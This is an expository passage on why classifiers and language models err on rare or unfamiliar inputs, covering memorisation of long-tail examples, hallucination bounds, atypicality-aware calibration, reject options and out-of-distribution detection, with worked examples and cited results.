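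The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a learner has little information about a subpopulation absent from its training data. A network that has learned the shape of a cat's face may recognise a hairless cat without having been trained on one. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results extend to typical data sets.

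### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real photographs. They define the memorisation of a training image as the chance that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the chance when the image is left out. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference in the chance of classifying the test image correctly.

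Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a random 70% of the training images for each network. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

In 1,015 cases, a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These cases involved 888 test images, 8.9% of the test set, and 774 of the 888 depended on just one training image. Feldman and Zhang then trained new networks without these memorised images. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the 888 images, so the removed images had helped the networks classify similar test images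 and had little effect on the rest, as the long-tail argument predicts.

Some of the effect is an artefact of how CIFAR-100 was assembled. When the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those were similar pictures from different series. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where 2.9% of test images depended on a memorised training image.

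The experiment does not show how much of the memorisation was useful. The networks memorised 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images to a similar degree, and at most 1,015 of these noticeably helped them classify a test image. The others may be outliers, or the 10,000 test images may include none that resemble them.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Becker, Konrad and colleagues tried the reverse experiment on vision transformers, a newer kind of network. They also gave every training image a random label and trained an extra layer to predict it from the network's internal features, which is possible only if the features identify individual images. They then penalised the network whenever the extra layer predicted the label correctly.

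The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% when the network was trained on all of ImageNet. It did not help with small subsets of ImageNet, and it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the network could no longer correctly predict the classes with few training images. Memorisation seems to matter most where examples are scarce. The gain on the full data set is harder to interpret, because the penalty partly moved memorisation from the last layers into earlier ones.

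*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. A hairless cat in an unusual pose might be one such combination.

### Facts that appear once in a language model's training data

A similar count gives a lower bound on the error rate of some language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern lets a model infer one from the others. They define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, only once.

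Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. In Feldman's illustration, about 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation, so by the same rule about 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations the learner has never seen. Guesses among ten classes on those inputs are wrong nine times in ten, which gives the 15% minimum error.

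To apply this to generated text, Kalai and colleagues turn generation into classification. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can also sort statements into valid and invalid by whether their probability exceeds a threshold. For a birthday missing from the training data, the model has no way to separate the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The paper proves that a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors, less some correction terms. For arbitrary facts this gives, with at least 99% probability,

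error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies.

If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the paper predicts errors on at least 20% of birthday questions. The formula's correction terms lower this figure for smaller data sets. Even with δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound guarantees nothing for a large enough training corpus without an added assumption about the probabilities.

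The floor applies to base models, which have learned only to imitate text. Their training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could usually lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact avoids the errors but has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues object that most tests give no credit for such an answer. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t, as under Chow's rule.

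Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to control in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and raised the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%. The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is compatible with an error rate below the singleton rate. Small transformer models fine-tuned on invented biographies also made fewer false statements when fewer of the facts appeared only once.

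### Measuring atypicality

Confidence alone does not reveal whether an input is rare. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose measuring rarity separately. They define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y),

where P(x | y) is the density of inputs like x within class y. An input is atypical if it is unusual for every class. The atypicality of a class is −log P(y), which is high when few training examples belong to it.

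In the snout example, an animal on the best boundary and a dog with a snout length of +2 both have an atypicality of 1.42, but the lowest possible chance of error is 50% for the first and 1.8% for the second. Atypicality therefore cannot replace confidence, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues use both to define four quadrants.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | Reliable: an ordinary golden retriever | Ambiguous: a picture that could be a hog or a comic book |
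| **Atypical** | Extrapolation: a toy hog | Untrustworthy: an origami hog |

The hairless cat that the classifier confidently calls a dog belongs in the extrapolation quadrant. The airplane might belong there too, because atypicality does not depend on whether an input is in-distribution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues intend this because they want good performance on all inputs, from common to rare.

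The true densities are unknown, so they are estimated by fitting one Gaussian distribution per class to the features in the network's second-to-last layer. For a language model, the measure used is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the prompt.

### A theorem about overconfidence

Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) grows with atypicality in a simple model. The inputs form a single bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, and a weighted sum of an input's coordinates determines the true probability of each of two classes. A logistic regression classifier learns these weights from n examples. Atypicality here is half the squared distance from the centre of the cloud.

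The theorem divides the inputs by atypicality into groups of equal size. The average overconfidence is never negative, and it rises from each group to the next more atypical one. It also grows as n shrinks. The proof requires small true weights, a small constant d/n and a large n.

A calculation shows why the weights must be small. Suppose a fitted model exaggerates every gap between the two class scores by a fifth.

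| True gap | True probability | Reported confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.2% | 1.0 points |

Inputs far from the centre tend to have larger gaps. While the gaps are small, this makes the classifier more overconfident on those inputs. Once the gaps are large, both probabilities approach 100% and the difference between them shrinks.

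The theorem covers only part of the problem of rare inputs. It assumes a single cloud of inputs with no subgroups and the same rule connecting inputs to labels everywhere, so it has no equivalent of a breed that the network never learned. In the proof, the model is more overconfident on atypical inputs because it gives them more extreme scores. This does not explain why a prediction would be less reliable on an atypical input than on a typical one with the same confidence.

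Yuksekgonul and colleagues found experimentally that, within the same range of confidence, a network trained on ImageNet was less accurate on atypical photographs than on typical ones. They also measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. For a standard ImageNet network, the error was 2.1% on the most typical fifth of photographs and 7.8% on the least typical fifth. For RoBERTa, a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding errors were 0.5% and 6.5%.

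The gaps were larger when training classes differed in size. The table compares the most typical group with the least typical. Each group is a fifth of the classes for the two photograph collections and a quarter of the prompts for the three text tasks. The text model is Alpaca, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Calibration error, most typical | Calibration error, least typical | Accuracy, most typical | Accuracy, least typical |
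|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT (objects) | 1.9% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 11.3% |
| Places365-LT (scenes) | 15.9% | 43.7% | 49.2% | 8.1% |
| Film reviews | 2.3% | 6.3% | 88.7% | 75.6% |
| Types of question | 13.9% | 20.7% | 74.4% | 54.4% |
| News topics | 18.0% | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.0% |

Rarity had a much weaker effect on calibration in the text tasks, and for question types and news topics the error did not rise steadily from group to group. Alpaca is far behind current models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that recent open models answering questions about medical images were overconfident in every condition tested, and that larger models were no better. That study did not examine rare cases separately, so it leaves open whether rarity still affects calibration in newer models.

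### Recalibration and the skin-lesion test

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant chosen on held-out labelled data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs need a larger constant than typical ones. A single value can therefore fix the average while leaving rare inputs overconfident. Their alternative adjusts the probability p(y) of each class according to

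log p_new(y) = φ(a) log p(y) + S_y + constant,

where φ is a quadratic function of atypicality and S_y is a separate correction for each class. For the standard ImageNet network, calibration error on the least typical fifth of photographs fell from 7.8% to 4.9% with temperature scaling and to 3.1% with their method.

They also tested their method on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs of skin conditions in nine classes. They compared it with ordinary temperature scaling and a version that fitted a separate temperature for each skin-tone group. Their method used no information about skin tone, yet it was 69% accurate on its worst group, while the other two were 63% accurate on their best. Its calibration error on its worst group was 7.2%, close to the others' 6.2% on their best.

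Some of the gain in accuracy could come from favouring the most common class. Temperature scaling cannot change a classifier's top prediction, but the class corrections can. Inflammatory conditions appear in 10,886 of the photographs, so a classifier that labelled every photograph "inflammatory" would be right on 66% of the collection. Overall accuracy also does not show whether the classifier detected more of the malignant melanomas, which make up 3.5% of the photographs.

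Conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only on average, is also less reliable for rare inputs. On ImageNet, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that label sets designed to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so less often for atypical photographs. Using separate thresholds for groups of photographs with similar confidence and atypicality reduced the shortfall, but for one of the two methods tested, it increased the average set size from 4.2 labels to 9.1.

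### Collecting more examples of the rare group

More training examples help when they carry information about future inputs. Including the memorised look-alikes in the training set raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the 888 test images that Feldman and Zhang identified. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a developer has to collect each birthday individually.

Repeating existing examples is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times near the end of fine-tuning T5-small, a small transformer model. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, but the model became no better at supplying a fact on request. They attribute the drop to the model producing frequently seen facts more often and uncertain ones less often. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition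 reduced them, by 8–10%.

A developer can also give rare classes more weight without collecting more data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report ImageNet-LT results for progressive balancing, a training method that compensates for uneven class sizes, and for their own recalibration method.

| Method | Accuracy, commonest fifth of classes | Accuracy, rarest fifth | Average over all fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
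| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 11.3% | 44.2% |
| Progressive balancing | 65.3% | 22.4% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary training, then recalibration | 62.7% | 31.8% | 49.8% |

Both methods improve accuracy on rare classes but reduce it on common ones. Average accuracy rises because the test set represents all classes equally. If nine in ten inputs came from the most common fifth of classes and the rest from the rarest fifth, progressive balancing would reduce accuracy from 65.6% to 61.0%. It may still be worth using if the rare classes are the dangerous ones.

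Adding new examples can avoid this trade-off, but someone has to find them. A developer who knows that hairless cats are the problem can obtain 100 photographs of them directly. If the problem group is unknown and makes up 1% of inputs, collecting 100 examples by random sampling requires labelling about 10,000 photographs. For a typical subpopulation seen once in Feldman's illustration, collecting ten more examples would require labelling about a million inputs. In the same illustration, doubling the training set would reduce the share of inputs from unseen subpopulations from 17% to about 12%, and a tenfold increase would reduce it to 2.4%.

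Finding the groups first could avoid much of that labelling, but Feldman and Zhang needed 4,000 trained networks to find them. They also tried retraining only the last layer, which was 720 times faster but identified only 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 for the full method.

Atypicality scores take much less compute, since they need only one trained network. Suppose a developer labels only the most atypical 5% of incoming photographs. If the whole 1% subgroup falls among them, one labelled photograph in five belongs to it, and 500 labels yield 100 examples. But the scores come from the network's features. If those features make a hairless cat look like an ordinary dog, its atypicality score will be low and the developer won't label it.

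## Theory: what a classifier can know about unfamiliar inputs

A machine can start to behave in a way that no training example covers, so by the early 1990s engineers who monitor machines were using density, the quantity behind atypicality scores. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson added a density threshold to Chow's rule. If the density at a new input is below the threshold, meaning that similar inputs are too rare, the classifier declines to answer. Otherwise it applies Chow's rule as before.

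*A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) credits Dubuisson and Masson with first using density in this way and with separating the two reasons for declining. Dubuisson and Masson called declining because of low density "distance rejection", now usually called "novelty rejection", and used "ambiguity rejection" for Chow's case. In the snout example, suppose the density threshold rejects the rarest 5% of animals and Chow's rule requires 90% confidence. The classifier then answers only if the snout length is between 1.10 and about 2.6 from zero in either direction, which is true of 43% of cats and dogs.

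An animal with a snout length of 10 shows why Chow's rule needs the second threshold. The probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e^(−20)), so the chance of error is about two in a billion. Yet fewer than one cat or dog in a billion billion has a snout length that extreme, and the classifier's training data contains nothing like it.

The arithmetic is correct. Both curves are practically zero at x = 10, but the dog curve is about 500 million times higher than the cat curve, so if the animal is either a cat or a dog, it is almost certainly a dog.

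### Why neural networks grow confident far from their data

Many neural networks extrapolate in the same way because they are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

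Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, applied this to distant inputs. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate.

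Suppose the dog score rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and the cat score by 0.3. Ignoring the constants, the gap is 2 after 10 units, 4 after 20 and 10 after 50, so the confidence in "dog" is 88%, then 98%, then 99.995%, and it approaches 100% as the distance grows. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the scores by 10 only means that the input must be ten times as far away to get the same confidence. A reject option based on confidence also fails, because it accepts inputs that are far enough away.

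The theorem has three conditions:

- No two classes may have identical weights in the final region, since the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider such a tie hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.
- It holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which the leading scores happen to rise at exactly the same rate.
- The inputs must be unbounded. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph may reach the edge of the permitted range long before the confidence becomes extreme.

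Because of the third condition, the theorem does not directly apply to images, and it does not predict how confident a cat-or-dog network will be about an airplane. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units, but not transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for every kind of classifier. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds a bump to the class scores, and the bump fades with distance. Far from all the examples every score is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove that with K classes each probability is within ε of 1/K whenever the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

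(1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

where γ controls how fast the bumps fade and α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, the confidence is at most 51% at any distance above 2.5. Chow's rule would then reject distant inputs, though it could not tell them from ambiguous ones.

For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues changed the training instead. They generated noise images, altered each one to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on the altered images. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. The training does not change how the network behaves along an unbounded line.

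### Low density is not enough

Dubuisson and Masson's threshold rejects an input at x = 10 whatever the confidence. But an input can be rare without being OOD, as the hairless cat is. To find the chance that an input is OOD, we also need to know how common such inputs are in the other source. Let π be the share of all inputs that are OOD, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of the familiar and OOD sources. Bayes' rule gives

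odds that x is OOD = π/(1 − π) × p_out(x)/p_in(x).

A low p_in(x) raises these odds only if p_out(x) is not equally low.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, each with standard deviation 1. The ratio of OOD density to familiar density is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x. Inputs at −3 and +3 are equally rare among familiar data, so a threshold on familiar density classifies both the same way. But if half of all inputs are OOD, the chance of being OOD is 0.03% at −3 and 98% at +3.

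Ranking inputs by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible in this case. Ranking them by familiar density gives 0.86. A worse model of the familiar data can do better than this. If a developer wrongly centres the model on −1, ranking by its density gives an AUROC only about 0.002 below the best, because the model gives most inputs on the right a lower density than those on the left. Li and colleagues show that the best centre for detection is infinitely far to the left, where the model does not fit the familiar data at all. A developer would have to know that the OOD inputs are on the right to choose such a centre deliberately.

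Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. In the same example, the density of familiar inputs peaks at x = 0. If a laboratory records e^x instead, the density peaks at the value that corresponds to x = −1, because the new scale spreads large values more thinly. A density threshold now rejects different inputs, even though the inputs themselves are the same. The density ratio doesn't change, because the new scale changes both densities by the same factor at each point.

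The level of detail a density model captures also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that tracks individual breeds rates a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which doesn't help detect out-of-distribution images such as airplanes.

Some researchers replace density with typicality, which measures whether an input resembles most samples from the source. With 3,072 independent normal values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but no sample comes near it. Li and colleagues object that whether an input counts as typical depends on the chosen feature. For example, the centre point's distance of zero is extremely unusual, but the average of its values is ordinary.

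A threshold on p_in, the density of in-distribution inputs, is the best detector of OOD inputs if those inputs are equally common everywhere, because the likelihood ratio then depends only on p_in. Anyone who uses a density threshold implicitly makes that assumption.

### The best rule for declining both kinds of input

The density ratio doesn't indicate whether a familiar input is ambiguous, so the best rule must also include the probability of error. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive this rule by comparing losses, as Chow did. For familiar inputs, they keep Chow's losses of 1 for an error and c for declining. For OOD inputs, let k be the loss from answering minus the loss from declining. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely known class.

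At a given x, familiar inputs occur in proportion to (1 − π)p_in(x) and OOD inputs in proportion to πp_out(x). Answering adds a cost of 1 − p(x) for the familiar ones and an extra cost of k for the OOD ones, while declining adds c for the familiar ones. Declining is cheaper when

(1 − π)p_in(x) × (1 − p(x)) + πp_out(x) × k > (1 − π)p_in(x) × c.

Dividing by (1 − π)p_in(x) gives the rule:

decline if (1 − p(x)) + k × π/(1 − π) × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c.

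The first term is the chance of error if the input is familiar. The second is k times the odds that the input is OOD. If no inputs are OOD, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's. If errors on familiar inputs don't matter, the first term drops out and only the density ratio remains. The classifier should always decline to answer where familiar inputs never occur. When it answers, it should choose the most likely known class.

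Users who find these costs hard to set can instead require the classifier to accept, say, at least 90% of familiar inputs and at most 5% of OOD inputs, and then minimise its error rate on the familiar inputs it accepts. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score is still a weighted sum of the chance of error and the density ratio. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) derives a score of the same form by limiting the total share of inputs that the classifier may decline.

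To apply the rule to the snout example, suppose that 95% of inputs are cats and dogs and the other 5% are unknown animals whose snout lengths are evenly distributed between −25 and 25. The penalty is 0.1 for declining a cat or dog, 1 for answering on an unknown animal, and 0 for declining an unknown animal, so k = 1.

| Snout length x | Chance of being OOD | Chance of error if familiar | Combined score | Best decision |
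|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 50% | 0.504 | decline |
| 1 | 0.5% | 12% | 0.124 | decline |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.027 | answer |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.2% | 0.041 | answer |
| 4 | 32% | 0.03% | 0.475 | decline |
| 5 | 94% | under 0.01% | 15.7 | decline |

The score can exceed 1 because its second term contains odds. The classifier answers when |x| is between 1.13 and 3.42. The next table compares this rule with simpler ones.

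| Rule | Cats and dogs declined | Unknown animals answered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, 90% confidence | 52% | 96% | 0.114 |
| Density threshold, rarest 5% declined | 5% | 11% | 0.161 |
| Both thresholds | 57% | 6% | 0.074 |
| Best combined rule | 54% | 9% | 0.072 |

Chow's rule gives an answer for nearly every unknown animal, and the density threshold gives one for every ambiguous cat or dog. Dubuisson and Masson's method, which uses both thresholds, performs only slightly worse than the best rule. It works well here because the unknown animals are evenly distributed, as a density threshold assumes.

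Confidence cannot replace the combined score, even when it is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs. Suppose one photograph has a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a dog. Another has a 9% chance of showing a cat, a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 90% chance of showing a fox, which the classifier was not trained to recognize. The classifier's probabilities for cat and dog must add up to one, so it rescales them and reports 90% confidence in "cat" for both photographs. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that using a confidence threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions for this reason. In their simplest example, the known classes are always equally likely, so confidence is constant while the chance of a new class varies.

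### The same training data, two different best rules

The combined rule depends on π and p_out, and neither can be estimated from a training set of familiar inputs. Suppose the unknown 5% are all foxes, whose snout lengths follow the same distribution as those of dogs. At x = 2, the chance that an input is OOD rises from 0.8% to 9.4%, and the combined score is 0.121, so the classifier should decline. With the same costs as before, the best rule answers "cat" when x is below −1.15 and declines everything else, so it never answers "dog".

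The developer has the same photographs of cats and dogs in both cases, so any method that uses only those photographs must produce the same rule for both, and more of them would not help. If the method produces the rule for evenly distributed animals and foxes appear instead, the average loss is 0.090, when 0.082 was possible. If it produces the fox rule and evenly distributed animals appear, the average loss is 0.105, when 0.072 was possible.

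*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this limit. It calls OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair of sources under consideration. No algorithm can do this if the pairs are unrestricted. The result also holds for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of accepting or declining them does not avoid the problem. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) extends the result to the task of declining both OOD inputs and likely errors.

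These theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible source, but a detector may still work on a particular one. Fang and colleagues also show that, if the familiar source is one of a finite number of candidates and inputs are bounded, learning is possible exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule is nearly the best for every OOD source that might accompany it. The evenly distributed animals and the foxes violate this condition because no single rule is nearly the best for both.

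*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that OOD detection may not be learnable even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps between the familiar examples, and an algorithm cannot determine which gaps belong to the OOD source. The paper then examines which further assumptions would help. Its results apply only to separating familiar from OOD inputs, not to detecting errors on familiar ones.

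| Assumption | Can an algorithm learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data? |
|---|---|
| The two sources never overlap | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and one of them has a density that changes smoothly | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar source has a density | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough |

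In the second and third rows, a developer can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance if the familiar region has a known maximum diameter.

The minimum distance is the easiest assumption to use. If no OOD input lies within a distance τ of a familiar one, the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. But covering all the familiar inputs can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are 10τ long. Each example covers a ball of radius τ, so covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Ten dimensions is at the low end of what Salvatore and colleagues measured for photographs of one class.

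A developer also can't check the distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs using familiar data alone. Assuming that they are far apart may be reasonable for a digit reader that might be shown a photograph of a shoe, but not for a cat-or-dog classifier that might be shown a fox. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have helpful properties of this kind.

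### What deployment data and known outliers add

The missing information can come from the inputs a system receives in use, even if nobody labels them. Suppose a developer records these inputs and trains a second classifier to tell them from an equal number of training inputs. An ideal second classifier gives the odds that x comes from deployment as

(1 − π) + π × p_out(x)/p_in(x).

Subtracting 1 − π from the original odds and then dividing by 1 − π gives the odds that x is OOD, which the combined rule needs. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the remaining unknown, π, from inputs that are certain to be familiar. If the OOD source never produces such inputs, the second term is zero for them and the original odds equal 1 − π.

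With the evenly distributed animals, the lowest odds are 0.954, at x = 0. This gives an estimate of 4.6% for π, slightly below the true 5%, because a few unknown animals also have snout lengths near zero. *SCOD* states that for the estimate to be exact, the OOD source must not contain a hidden portion of the familiar source.

Both papers also assume that familiar inputs have the same distribution in deployment as in training. A stream of 47.5% cats, 47.5% dogs and 5% foxes has the same distribution of snout lengths as a stream of 47.5% cats and 52.5% dogs. If the share of dogs may have changed since training, it is therefore impossible to tell from unlabelled data whether there are any foxes.

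Franc, Paplham and Prusa tested the approach with ImageNet as the familiar data and five other image collections as OOD data. Their measure gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates for familiar images. Depending on the collection, this average was 9.4% to 17.5% for confidence alone, 12.7% to 16.7% for the estimated density ratio alone, and 4.2% to 7.4% for the weighted sum. This supports the theory that a detector needs both terms. However, the conditions were favourable, because half of the unlabelled images were OOD and came from the same collection as the OOD test images.

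A developer without deployment data can collect likely outliers and train a detector on them. The developer is then guessing p_out, so the benefit depends on how good the guess is. Narasimhan and colleagues compared a detector trained on a mixture of familiar images and outliers with two that combined existing scores and used only familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the outlier-trained detector beat both others on five of seven collections when the training and test outliers came from the same collection, but in only three of ten comparisons when they came from different ones. Li and colleagues likewise found that adding an "anything else" class to a classifier worked only for new objects that resembled the outliers in its training set.

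## Controlled experiments: separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity

A detector's failure on real photographs usually has several causes. Researchers can isolate one by choosing both the training classes and the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues did this for the two signals that most detectors use, the network's internal features and its confidence.

### Unseen dogs among familiar cats

A ResNet-18 image classifier trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. Mahalanobis distance, calculated from a normal distribution fitted to the features of each class, measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre, relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. When photographs of dogs were added, this distance separated them from the familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

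The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have. Training did not reward any feature that separates cats from dogs, so distances between features could not distinguish them.

In a similar test, LeNet-5, a much smaller network trained on cars and trucks, labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks. Its confidence in those answers had almost the same distribution as its confidence for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could reliably separate the two groups.

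Networks with two or three classes exaggerate the problem, so Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks. These have to separate 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so they need features that distinguish one furry animal from another.

### Ambiguous photographs and confident errors

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label. A picture of a desk, for instance, may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out the photographs with more than one valid label. The networks were appropriately less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. But the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects from outside the 1,000 classes, was only about 0.6. A threshold that rejects most of the new objects would also reject many of the familiar scenes.

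Rejecting a scene like the desk, which contains both a keyboard and a mouse, is a worse mistake than rejecting the cat behind the sofa. Either label is correct for the desk, so rejecting it withholds a correct answer from the user whichever one the network gives.

The opposite error occurs when a network is confident about an unfamiliar input. Textures, a collection of surface-pattern photographs, includes a class called "striped". Every confidence-type score that Li and colleagues tried was about as bad as guessing at distinguishing images in this class from ImageNet photographs.

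They also measured FPR@95 for 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. Detectors based on confidence accepted 66.5% of OOD photographs on average. Detectors based on the largest logit, a smoothed version of it, or the entropy of the probabilities each accepted more than 60%. The table gives the confidence results for three of the networks.

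| Network | ImageNet-OOD accepted | Textures accepted | iNaturalist accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

The last of these is a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, so its advantage may come partly from similar objects in that data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, also detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than other networks of similar accuracy.

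Acceptance rates were even higher for BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted 96% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions and 83% of pairs from one based on Wikipedia questions. But the caption collection uses the same three answers as BART's training data, so many of the accepted pairs may have received the right answer. The photographs are better evidence about errors because every answer about a new class is wrong.

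### A detector trained on the OOD data

These failures could occur because the networks' features lack the necessary information or because the scores don't use it. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to distinguish familiar photographs from OOD ones using the features that an ImageNet network computes for them. They tested it on photographs it had not seen. A real detector has no access to the OOD data, so the oracle indicates how well any detector could do with those features. If its AUROC is 0.95, they count the remaining 0.05 as error that no feature-based method can remove.

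For ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 0.05 with ViT-G/14 DINOv2. The error is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw flat boundaries between the two groups. A more flexible oracle might detect differences that this one did not.

Existing detectors also did much worse than the oracle, so they were not using information in the features. One reason is that most feature directions are irrelevant to any particular kind of OOD input, and differences along them obscure the useful ones. Li and colleagues kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the combined familiar and OOD features varied most, choosing whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks.

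But the useful directions depend on the OOD data. With one of the vision transformers, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. A developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs the detector will face cannot choose the directions in advance. Adding the Mahalanobis and confidence scores together did not solve this problem, since it helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

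Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different signal, how a network's output changes when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings covering images, text and documents, a classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched it.

Balachandran also shows that a poor score can come from a faulty test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 at separating office memos from other documents, far worse than guessing. The memos were meant to be unfamiliar, but they were one of the network's training classes, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This fault cannot explain the result with dogs, which were not in any of the three training classes.

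### Uncertainty from ambiguity and from limited knowledge

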